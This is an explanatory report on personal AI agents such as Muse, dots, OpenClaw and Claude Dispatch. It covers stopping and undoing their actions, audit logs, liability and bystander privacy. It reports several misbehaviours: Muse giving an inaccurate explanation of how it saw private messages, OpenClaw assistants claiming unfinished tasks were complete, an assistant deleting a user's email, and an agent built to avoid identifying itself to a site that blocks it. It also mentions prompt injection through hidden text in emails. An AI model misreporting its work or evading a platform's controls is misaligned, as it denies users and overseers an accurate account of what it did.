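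A user whose only passkey or login code is on a lost phone can't log in from a borrowed laptop to revoke the phone's access, and people often discover this too late. A second registered device or a printed recovery code solves the problem, but only if the user set it up beforehand. Stopping a task could reasonably require less proof of identity than starting one, since a prankster who pauses the assistant usually does less harm than a thief who keeps using it.

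### Four products compared

In December 2026, OpenAI added a view that lists what a dot, one of its personal agents, is doing across ChatGPT, Slack and text messages, and what it is monitoring in the background. Users can delete tasks there, and Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that they can also stop them. Users can also pause a dot, but Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* warns that they may have to separately stop each scheduled task and any work the dot has passed to ChatGPT Work or Codex. Some tasks could therefore run to completion after the user pauses the dot.

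Anthropic advises users to know, before they enable Dispatch, how to quickly disconnect the devices or revoke access. The set-up guide that contains this advice doesn't list the steps or describe a stop command for the phone.

| Product | Stopping a running task | What may continue or return | Unlinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | Listed phrases, /stop, or killing the process | Background programs, schedules, and helpers after a restart | Remove the device or sender; replace tokens |
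| Claude Dispatch | Close the desktop app or let the computer sleep | Missed scheduled tasks, under the February 2026 rule | Set-up guide advises it without giving steps |
| dots | Stop or delete the task in the activity view | Scheduled and delegated work, after a pause | Disconnect each account; log out of sessions |
| Muse | Unclear | Work in Meta's cloud after the phone is off | Disconnect individual apps |

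Disconnecting an app from Muse, as Matt Robb did, may not stop a task already under way. To test safely whether a running task can be stopped, users of any of these products could ask the assistant to write twenty short notes, try to stop it from the phone after the third, and check whether more appear.

### Putting things back

An action is easiest to reverse when the assistant has only prepared it. If the assistant leaves the email to Dana as a draft, the tenant can delete it without affecting anyone else.

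Delayed sending extends this a little. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it before it is sent. That is too short for a tenant who learns about the email from a notification. An assistant's gateway could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, which would give the tenant time to cancel the email to the wrong Dana from the phone. The gateway itself has to enforce the delay and handle the cancellation, for the same reasons that apply to a stop command. A similar delay on bulk deletions would probably have given Yue time to reach her Mac mini.

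A bin lets the user reverse deletions after a task has run. Yue's assistant had moved her mail to the bin and the archive instead of erasing it, and Gmail normally keeps binned mail for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered most of it. But the bin would also have held messages she had deleted on purpose, and the archive would have held messages she had archived herself. Restoring only the messages the assistant moved requires a record of them. Ordinary software should use that record to restore them, because asking the same assistant to do it means trusting it with another bulk operation.

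A snapshot saves the state of a desktop folder or disk at a particular moment. If the software takes one before each task, the user can restore the files if the task goes wrong. Restoring a whole disk also discards whatever the user has written since, so restoring individual files is usually better. The snapshots need to be stored where the assistant can't delete them, because it might do so if told to free up disk space. Snapshots can't restore mail that the assistant has deleted from an online account.

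Some actions cannot be fully undone, and a later action can only partly make up for them. The tenant can move an appointment back to its old time, but someone may already have cancelled a childminder. A shop may delay a refund or keep a fee. Tom's Guide distinguishes between finding a refund policy, requesting a refund and receiving one. If an assistant reports "refund done" when it has only requested the refund, the purchase has not yet been undone.

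A user can't undo a disclosure. Once the former dentist has opened the lease, the tenant can ask the dentist to delete it, but the dentist may still remember the rent. Some messaging services let a sender delete a message from the recipient's phone, but this doesn't remove any screenshots the recipient has taken.

Information the assistant itself has learned is nearly as hard to take back. Disconnecting an app from a dot does not erase what the dot has already retained from it. To clear that information, the user must delete the whole dot, and Engadget notes that even this leaves any chats, files and memories that ChatGPT saved separately. After a leak, the user can only limit what other people can do with the information. The tenant can change an exposed password in a minute and get a new bank card within days, but Robb could not reasonably have moved house because of an exposed address.

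## What record shows who ordered what and what was done?

On 19 September 2026, Muse sent Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc. magazine, a notification with an idea for an article. The idea came from his private chat with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones in Apple's Messages app. Muse also mentioned a message from Aten's editor about a Monday deadline, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. Aten had installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing such assistants. Meta had released the Mac app, which can read Messages with the user's permission, two days earlier. Aten insists he never gave that permission.

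Aten asked Muse how it knew. "I only saw the notification preview, not your actual Messages database," it replied, according to his account quoted in Business Today. Aten then found that Muse had been syncing the Messages database on his Mac and had reached row 187,462, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. He took this to mean that Muse had synced thousands of items from his message history. He also reported that Muse did not have Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, and did not appear in the system's list for it.

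Meta replied on 30 September. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that Muse can read message content only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector inside Muse, as reported in The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Meta's David Singleton added that even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections. He also said that Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*.

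Tests by other developers support Meta's account of how the permission works. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, reports that macOS blocked his own Mac app when he added test code to read the Messages database. When he tried to reach the database by controlling another app that might have had access, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. If Muse did read the database, it almost certainly had Full Disk Access. An app cannot grant itself that access and can only open the right page of the system settings, where the user has to add the app by hand. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, concludes that Muse seems to have asked for the permission and that Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand what he was doing.

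Singleton's assurance is more convincing for Full Disk Access, which macOS enforces, than for the connector, which is a switch in Meta's own app. Patrick Wardle, who found the flaw in Muse's Mac app, noted that an app with Full Disk Access can technically read chats and nearly every other file. When asked why Muse would be unable to do so, Meta's press office repeated Singleton's statement word for word, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l'Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse*.

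Aten's row number is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it marks a position in the database. A program that started with last week's messages could show almost the same number as one that started with the first message. The row number still counts against Muse's claim that it saw only previews.

A forgotten permission seems the most likely explanation, but Centrum.cz lists others that nobody has ruled out, including a misleading settings screen, a misreading of what Muse had synced, and a bug. A dated record of three events would probably show which explanation is right: when someone turned on Full Disk Access for Muse, when someone turned on the connector, and when Muse first read the database. Tsai points out that macOS gives users no way to see what an app with Full Disk Access has done.

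Apple responded on 2 October by promising to require "very explicit user action" before an app gets such access. A test version of macOS 27.3 displays a warning and lets the user limit an app to particular folders, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI*. Permissions that users granted earlier, including any they have forgotten, stay valid until they revoke them. The changes should make consent clearer, but users still need a record to find out what an app read last month.

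### Why the assistant's explanation is not a log

An audit log is a record of orders, decisions and actions kept for later review. Software writes each entry when the event happens. In Aten's case, a language model composed the answer afterwards, from whatever information it had at that moment. The model may have had the content of his chat but no record of how that content had arrived. Models in that position often produce a plausible explanation, and notifications were plausible because Muse can read them on Android phones. The explanation could have been wrong without any attempt to hide something.

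Other assistants have also given unreliable accounts of their work. Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw assistants sometimes reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed it was not. The apology Summer Yue's assistant wrote after deleting her email was equally poor evidence of what had gone wrong.

Users should not have to rely on such answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". Neither Aten nor Meta seems to have publicly cited an entry from it, although an entry showing where the article idea came from would have been more useful than any of the arguments about what macOS allows.

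An assistant could still help its user understand a long log. Ordinary software would fetch the entries and display them next to the model's summary, so the user could check the summary against them. The model should have no tools for sending or changing anything while it summarises, because a full log contains the emails the assistant has read and would expose the model again to any instructions hidden in them.

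### One task, three machines

If the tenant's lease goes astray, the evidence will be spread across the phone, the gateway and the desktop. Here is a short invented log of the whole task, in which every entry carries the same task identifier, L-204:

| Entry | Recorded by | Time (p.m.) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phone | 2.10.02 | The tenant's app, unlocked with a fingerprint, sends "Send Dana the signed lease from my desktop" |
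| 2 | Gateway | 2.10.03 | Accepts the order from the paired phone; model version 5.2, policy version 31 |
| 3 | Desktop | 2.10.09 | Searches the Documents folder and returns two leases |
| 4 | Gateway | 2.10.12 | Finds Dana Reid's address in the saved contacts |
| 5 | Gateway | 2.10.15 | Asks the phone to confirm this year's lease, identified by its hash, to Dana Reid |
| 6 | Phone | 2.10.41 | The tenant approves with a fingerprint |
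| 7 | Gateway | 2.10.42 | Allows "send email" with that file and address, under the permission to email saved contacts |
| 8 | Desktop | 2.10.44 | Sends the email from the personal account; the mail provider accepts it and returns a message number |

The phone app creates the identifier and sends it with the order, and the gateway passes it on with every tool call. If the order came through WhatsApp, the assistant's maker would have no software on the phone to write the first entry. The gateway would then have to create the identifier and record the WhatsApp account and message number.

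Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match the three logs by time, and clocks differ. If the desktop's clock ran a minute slow, its log would show the email leaving before the tenant had asked for it. Each entry should therefore also include a reference to the earlier entry that led to it. This reference matters more when the assistant works on several tasks at once or has passed part of a job to a helper.

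A reviewer needs nine things from such a log. Each of them answers a different question:

| What the log should hold | Entries | What nobody can establish without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender and channel | 1, 2 | Whether the order came from the tenant's phone or another approved account |
| Original words | 1 | Whether the tenant asked for the signed lease or the model chose it |
| Other text that influenced the action | 3, 4 | Whether the address came from the contacts or a stranger's email |
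| Permission relied on | 7 | Whether the tenant had allowed this kind of email |
| Confirmation and answer | 5, 6 | Which Dana the tenant saw before approving |
| Exact tool call | 7 | Which file and address the assistant used |
| Host | 8 | Which machine and account to examine or disconnect |
| Result | 8 | Whether the email left, and whether it left twice |
| Software and policy versions | 2 | Whether a later update has changed the behaviour |

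Axios reports that Muse's permissions can apply to a particular task, service, transaction or period. The log therefore has to record the limits in force at the time of the action and the date the user set them, not just that permission existed. Otherwise a later change in the settings would make an old unauthorised action look authorised, or the reverse. Aten and Meta disagree about two items, the permission and the source of the text.

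Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that ordinary application logs may record an agent's final call to a service without the prompt, retrieved document or tool result that led to it. It had to extend its monitoring to the whole session, and it now records the identities of the person and the agent separately. In the lease case, a log of the final call alone would show an email to the former dentist but not why the assistant chose that address.

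Even a full log shows only what the model received, not which passage led to the decision. An investigator who suspects a stranger's email can run the same model version on the same input with and without that email. If the assistant proposes the dentist's address in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none without it, the email is very probably the cause. This test needs the original text, the exact software version and many runs, because a model can respond differently to identical input. The sending tool should be disconnected during the test.

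The mail provider's records are a useful check on the log because the assistant usually cannot rewrite them. The message number in entry 8 links the two, although the provider may be unable to tell the assistant's emails from the tenant's.

### Chaining the entries together

An intruder who sends the lease to a stranger may also edit the log to hide it. Software can make such edits detectable by linking the entries with a hash function H:

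h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry number i, and h_i is the code stored with that entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. For three entries the software computes:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

Each code depends on the entry beside it and on all the entries before it. Suppose somebody changes the second entry so that the tenant appears to have approved a different recipient. With invented codes, shortened to four characters, the result might be:

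| Entry | Stored code | Code recomputed after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e₁: the tenant orders the lease | 4c1f | 4c1f |
| e₂: the tenant approves Dana Reid | a930 | 07be |
| e₃: the desktop sends the email | d25a | 91c4 |

A checker recomputes the codes in order and finds the first mismatch at e₂. Removing e₂, swapping it with e₃ or inserting an entry between them would also cause a mismatch.

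An intruder who controls the whole log can get past this check by editing e₂ and then recomputing h₂ and h₃, which makes the chain consistent again. The intruder can also delete the last entry, since e₁ and e₂ form a valid chain on their own. To detect either change, the checker needs a copy of h₃ that the intruder could not alter. For example, the gateway could send its latest code to the phone after each task. That protects everything up to the last code sent, but an intruder can still rewrite later entries.

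The chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the assistant starts a background program that emails the lease directly and writes no log entries, e₁, e₂ and e₃ will still match their codes. The tenant might find the extra email by comparing the log with the provider's list of sent mail. A better design gives the sending credential only to a component that writes a log entry before each use, so that no email can be sent without being logged.

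A hash chain also does not prevent false entries. If malware writes "tenant approved" into the log before the software computes the code, the code will be valid even though the entry is false. A hash chain would likewise have preserved Muse's explanation about notifications unchanged. A signature from the phone's own key makes an approval harder to fake, though malware on the phone might still produce a signed false approval.

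### What users can see today

Users of current products mostly cannot see records of this kind. The products tend to offer an activity view instead, which may list only what the assistant is doing now, as the one in dots does. Investigating last week's email requires a history of past actions.

| Product | What the user can look at | Who else can reach it | Export and deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
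| OpenClaw | Saved transcripts and logs on the gateway's machine | Any person or program with access to those files | The owner can copy or delete them |
| Claude Dispatch | The outcome on the phone; the steps in the desktop session | Anyone using the linked account or the unlocked desktop | Unclear for a full action log |
| dots | Current tasks and background monitoring | OpenAI runs the service | Users can delete tasks; deleting the dot leaves chats and files that ChatGPT saved separately |
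| Muse | An audit trail of past and planned actions | Meta, at least until it offers machines encrypted with the user's key | Unclear for individuals; no company-wide export found |

OpenClaw's owner has the most direct access to its records. But if the assistant runs without a sandbox, it may be able to delete or edit the same files, so an assistant that makes a mistake could destroy the evidence of it. An owner willing to set up a second machine that accepts additions but no changes could preserve the evidence by copying new entries to it.

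An employer may be unable to see Muse's activity at all. Columbus found nothing in Meta's launch documentation or the product that would export Muse's records to a company's security monitoring system or let an administrator review them. Employees can also give Muse an API key, a password-like code for a service. This doesn't create an OAuth grant, so a company that monitors only OAuth grants will miss the connection. In one test, Muse added a row to a connected Google Sheet in nine seconds. Columbus used a personal account with no company systems attached, so the test doesn't show whether an employer's controls would have recorded or blocked the change.

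Tools made for companies record more. Microsoft told customers that its records for AI agents include who wrote a prompt and which tools and knowledge sources the agent used, and that it bases its investigations on these records. A household may need the same information after a mistaken payment but has no security team to search it. A page for each task showing the order, approval and result would be more useful to a tenant than an export of raw entries.

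No published study seems to have given ordinary users an assistant's log and measured how often they could work out what had happened. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. When Matt Robb went through the records with Meta, he discovered that he had chosen "Allow Always". Aten found a row number in a database and drew a conclusion that the number alone can't support. Both men review technology for a living, so people with less experience would probably find raw logs harder to interpret. Reece, a programmer who had tested the permission himself, wrote that it was "really hard to go back in time" and work out what had gone wrong.

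### A second copy of every message

A log complete enough to settle Aten's dispute would contain parts of his conversations with other people, so it would be another place from which someone could steal them. Fortune (2026) reported the same concern about a ChatGPT plugin that searches Apple Messages, because a user who grants access also shares other people's information. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, Apple made the same point about Full Disk Access.

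The software can keep much of the log without storing the messages themselves. It needs only the file's hash to show that the assistant sent the lease the tenant approved. It can record that a detail came from "an email received at 9.14 a.m." without copying the email. Passwords and tokens don't belong in the log, because a thief could use them.

Some questions can't be answered from a record that leaves out content. If a stranger's email contained a hidden instruction and is no longer in the mailbox, an investigator can't recover the instruction from a hash of the email. The software could store the full text of whatever the model read, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, then delete it after a month and keep the shorter record for longer. A month may be too short for a standing task that goes wrong slowly, such as one that copies each week's mail to an extra address.

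Deletion also conflicts with the hash chain, because removing an entry breaks it. One solution is to store the message outside the chain and put only a code for it inside:

c = H(r ‖ message)

The value r is a long random number stored with the message. If the user deletes the message and r, c remains and the chain can still be verified, but nobody can recover the message from c. If c were computed without r, anyone could hash a list of likely messages, such as "yes" and "no", and compare the results with c.

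Users should be able to delete their own messages from the log, but an intruder with access to the user's session would also want to delete them. Requiring a fresh login and delaying the deletion by a few days would give the user a chance to notice it. The delay is a real problem for someone who needs to remove a message quickly, for instance because a violent partner has access to the same account.

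Encrypting the log with the user's key also has drawbacks. Once Meta introduces the version of Muse whose log it cannot read, users in a dispute like Robb's will have to choose which records to hand over, and those who have lost their key will have none to provide.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The company that provides the system and any organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

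These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Most work by a personal assistant will probably fall outside them even then. Sending a lease to Dana is not on the list of high-risk uses, but an employer that had an assistant rank job applicants could be covered. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI also don't apply to people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes, so the tenant would have no logging duty.

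For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but lets the provider choose which fields to record. It does not require a hash chain, and it gives users no general right to read the log. European data-protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, which could include parts of an assistant's log. If the company did not record which permission the assistant relied on, the copy could not include that information.

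## Who answers for the action, and what say do other people have?

A complete log could show how Muse came to book the non-refundable Airbnb stay that a Meta employee complained about, but not who should pay for it. Contract law determines whether the host can hold her to the booking. If so, she still has to find out whether Meta or her bank will cover the loss. Whether Airbnb had to let Muse use her account is a separate question. An assistant's purchase can be binding, and the user may have to pay for its mistakes, whether or not the site allows assistants.

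### Bound by a program

In the United States, the main rule on contracts made by software is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and an individual can also form one. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary treats the program as a tool and generally holds the person who uses it responsible for the results.

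The employee therefore couldn't get out of the booking just because she never saw it. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract, and most of the grounds for getting out of it, to ordinary contract law. The section fits a program that reorders printer paper when stock falls below ten boxes, as its owner set it to do, better than an assistant that is asked to "help with my trip" and books a room, which may be something neither its user nor its maker chose. The drafters foresaw that programs might come to act more independently and left the courts to deal with it.

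Section 10 of the same Act lets an individual undo an error, such as ordering 11 lamps instead of one, if the seller's program gave no chance to correct it and the buyer reports it promptly without having benefited. This gives the employee limited help. It is unclear whether an assistant's mistake counts as an error by the individual, and most checkout pages offer a chance to correct the order, which the assistant will have clicked past.

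In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed Jake Moffatt. After his grandmother died, he got a reply from the chatbot saying he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

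The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. More importantly, Air Canada's chatbot was on its own website, where the company could test and correct the answers. If the tenant's assistant, Muse, misinforms Dana about the lease, it does so while acting for the tenant, as the chatbot did for Air Canada. But the tenant can't inspect or repair Muse. The decision may be more useful against Muse's maker if Muse gives its own user false information, although the maker could point to any warnings and exclusions the user accepted at sign-up.

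### Who bears the loss

If the host keeps the money, the employee might turn to her card company, since US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use at $50. But a payment isn't unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A thief with a stolen card number has no such authority, but the case is much harder to classify when the cardholder connected an assistant to the card and the assistant then misread an instruction.

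The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are similar. A consumer who gives another person the means of access is generally liable for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Legislators wrote this rule with relatives and carers in mind. If a court treats an assistant as a tool, the transfer may count as the consumer's own. Either way, a user whose assistant is misusing an account should notify the bank as well as disconnect the assistant.

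A claim against the maker is possible but uncertain. Consumer software terms usually limit what the maker owes, and the sums are often too small to justify a lawsuit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wasted booking.

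### The customer agreed and the shop refused

The best-known dispute over access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorise this, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

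In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's assistant, Comet, from Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, the customer could not give the assistant a permission that Amazon had refused. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold within days (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

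On 4 August the appeals court overturned the ban, basing its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, not on whose permission counted. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the court's reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool. The court therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

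In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had ruled against a company that acted on Facebook with its users' permission. The judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity distinguished that ruling partly because the earlier court had assumed, without much analysis, that the company itself was accessing Facebook's servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that they were also concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals. He quotes their warning that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does.

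Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

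Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on 1 December that, in the latest ruling, the judge had trimmed the amended complaint but refused to dismiss Amazon's claims over the assistant on iPhones and iPads. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The device could matter a good deal, since the August ruling depended on the customer's own browser contacting Amazon.

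For the same reason, the August ruling may give less protection to Muse, dots and Gemini Spark, which by default work from their companies' data centres. Ropes & Gray expect a court could decide differently where the assistant communicates directly with the other site's servers. Meta might reply that each user's virtual machine is in effect the user's own computer. There is some precedent for that kind of argument. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites a case about the cable company Cablevision, whose subscribers recorded programmes on equipment the company ran. The court held that the subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button.

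The ruling also did not give anyone a right to enter. In a footnote, the court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking such terms can have serious consequences. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. It won an appeal on the anti-hacking law but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, partly for using fake profiles, and accepted a judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. If the customer is the one using the site, the customer may also be the one breaking its terms. Goldman asks what claims Amazon might bring against users. For most people, a closed account seems more likely than a lawsuit.

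### Amazon shuts out Muse

Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of Sunday, 20 September, without waiting for a court. Customers who sent Muse to shop there got a pop-up warning that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

Amazon complains that Meta never disclosed that Muse would access the shop, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta promises that Muse never sees the passwords it uses, but this only partly addresses the last complaint because Meta still stores them. Amazon may reasonably want to know who holds its customers' passwords.

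Other complaints are more commercial. Amazon objects that assistants bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so offer people products that aren't based on their shopping history, though some customers might prefer that. Perplexity says Amazon is hostile because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

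Amazon compares assistants to food-delivery apps, which it argues should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's meals to the public as part of its own business, while Muse enters an account the customer already has to do something the customer could do by hand. Muse is more like a friend the customer sends to collect dinner, except that it works for a competitor and may be acting for several million people.

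### The case for a right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that account holders should have a limited right to use a personal AI assistant. The assistant must act as the user's representative and do only what the user is already allowed to do, and the user must be able to revoke its authority. The right covers only the choice between doing a task by hand and doing it through software. It would not let an assistant defeat security checks, exceed limits on the number of requests, or collect more of other people's data than the task requires.

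Their case is partly about fairness to users, but mainly about investment. A maker has to spend money adapting its assistant to a particular site. Once it has, a site that can block the assistant at will can demand most of the benefit. A maker that expects this won't spend the money. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The model divides the benefit by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user, a maker and a platform can together produce a benefit worth 60, and the maker must first spend 25. If the platform can veto the assistant, there is no benefit unless all three take part, so each gets 60 ÷ 3 = 20. The maker would lose 5, so it stays out, although the project would have produced a net gain of 35.

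Now suppose the user has a right to delegate, so that the user and the maker can produce 48 without the platform's cooperation. There are six possible orders of joining. The maker adds 48 when it joins after the user but before the platform, and 60 in each of the two orders in which it joins last. It adds nothing in the other three:

maker's share = (48 + 60 + 60) ÷ 6 = 28

The user also gets 28. The maker now gains 3 and goes ahead. The platform's share has fallen from 20 to 4, so it has a financial reason as well as a security reason to resist assistants.

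The security concern is still valid. Zhang and Xu accept that automated use can overload a site, weaken the signals the site uses to detect fraud, and expose other people's data. A maker that pays for better safeguards gets only part of the benefit, because some of the harm they prevent would have fallen on the platform or on strangers. An unconditional right to delegate would therefore lead makers to spend too little on safety.

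Certification is one proposed compromise. A platform could not refuse an assistant merely for being automated if the assistant met standards for user authorisation, audit records, request limits, data use and security. It could still block any assistant that failed to meet them. At present, an assistant that identifies itself is easier to block, which creates an incentive to hide, as Perplexity evidently understood. Certification would change that incentive because certified assistants would gain access by identifying themselves.

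The paper's simulations use assumed values and do not estimate what would happen at Amazon or anywhere else. Certification would also need a body that both sides trusted, and a law or agreement requiring platforms to accept its decisions. Large makers could probably afford the process more easily than a volunteer project such as OpenClaw. Still, the proposal addresses the strongest objection from each side, unlike a platform veto or an unlimited right for users.

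### The people in the mailbox

Dana has no say in any of this. When the tenant connects a mailbox, the assistant can read years of Dana's messages along with the tenant's. The tenant could always have shown one of Dana's messages to a friend, but a friend would not normally read the whole correspondence, keep notes on it and compare it with the tenant's calendar.

In a group chat, a single member can expose everyone. If each of n members independently has a probability p of using an assistant that reads the chat, the probability that at least one does is:

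1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten members and a 5% chance for each, the chance that it happens with at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chances aren't really independent, because friends tend to adopt the same products. But a careful member can't do much alone to protect a large group.

Meta responded to complaints about Muse reading notifications by saying that people explicitly grant the permissions it uses. That response addresses the user, but it does not help the sister who wrote to a Meta employee on Signal, because nobody asked her permission.

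Messaging services can restrict what software on the receiving device may capture. In May 2025, Signal's Windows app began blocking screenshots of its window by default to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable. Signal said Microsoft had given developers no more targeted way to do this. It also acknowledged that the block could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, so users can turn it off. The block doesn't stop an assistant from reading notifications, so the recipient has to hide message text there using a separate setting. Dana can't control either setting on the tenant's devices.

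European data-protection law exempts people who handle others' data for purely personal purposes, so the tenant would usually have no duties to Dana under it. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the means of handling the data. Dana may therefore have rights against the assistant's maker, but would first have to find out that the tenant uses an assistant.

### What researchers have tested

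*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without combining the results into one estimate. The team searched five research databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. Three team members screened the 3,470 records left after removing duplicates, read 237 in full and kept 48. Further searches and citation checks added ten studies, bringing the total to 58.

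The review identified 118 separate risks in these studies. For example, an assistant might confuse one speaker with another, carry private information from one person's conversation into another's, or obey someone who had no authority. The studies supported 94 of the risks with their own evidence and the other 24 with arguments. They had implemented or tested responses to only 32 of the risks and had only proposed responses to another 70. The review recorded no response to the remaining 16.

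Some of the tested responses protect outsiders, such as filters that remove the voices of passers-by before the model processes a recording, and software that crops other people out of camera images. Notices that an assistant is listening and ways for bystanders to opt out are mostly proposals. Correspondents such as Dana have had less attention than people who share an assistant. Of the 123 entries in the review's count of the people involved, only 23 were for people affected indirectly, and eight of those were for people who appeared in somebody else's messages or files.

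Chen and colleagues also looked for evidence that controls on authority still hold when the assistant acts. Several studies tested individual controls, such as tying an instruction to a particular person, limiting access, or recording where evidence came from, but no included study showed that such controls reliably prevent an invalid approval or false evidence from leading to a consequential action. In one study, an invalid approval still led to a booking, and planted evidence ended up in a completed transaction.

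This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that no working system exists. The review excluded papers that introduced a protective mechanism without documenting a risk to several people, so it may have missed some relevant defences. It did not systematically cover company reports or legal cases, and 30 of its 58 studies were preprints. Chen and colleagues also warn that the number of risks in the literature doesn't measure how often people suffer them.

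Better protection for outsiders can create a new privacy risk. To keep Dana's information separate from the tenant's, an assistant has to record which information is Dana's, so it may end up holding a better organised file on Dana than before.

### Dividing the responsibility

A common principle in law and economics puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Applied to personal assistants in the United States, it might give this division:

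| What went wrong | Who should probably bear the loss | State of the law in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user regrets a purchase that they clearly ordered | User | Largely settled, since a program can form a contract |
| The assistant exceeded a spending limit set in the product | Maker, after the user has paid an innocent seller | Unsettled, and the maker's terms may exclude the claim |
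| Hidden text on the seller's page misled the assistant | Seller, if it planted the text | Old rules on fraud should apply, but their use for assistants is largely untested |
| A thief used a stolen card number | Card company, above the user's capped share | Settled for credit cards |
| The assistant entered a site that refuses assistants | User or maker, depending on who controlled the entry | Sites may set terms; the maker's liability is before the courts |
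| The assistant disclosed a correspondent's secret | User if they ordered it, otherwise mainly the maker | Depends on the state and the kind of information |

If users had to pay for every mistake, makers would have too little reason to improve their assistants, because thousands of small losses that nobody sues over cost makers almost nothing. If makers had to pay for everything, a cautious company could protect itself by having the assistant ask about every step, and users would soon approve prompts without reading them. Holding makers liable when an assistant breaks a limit that the user set in the product seems a reasonable middle course. It would reward makers for offering precise limits and enforcing them in ordinary software.

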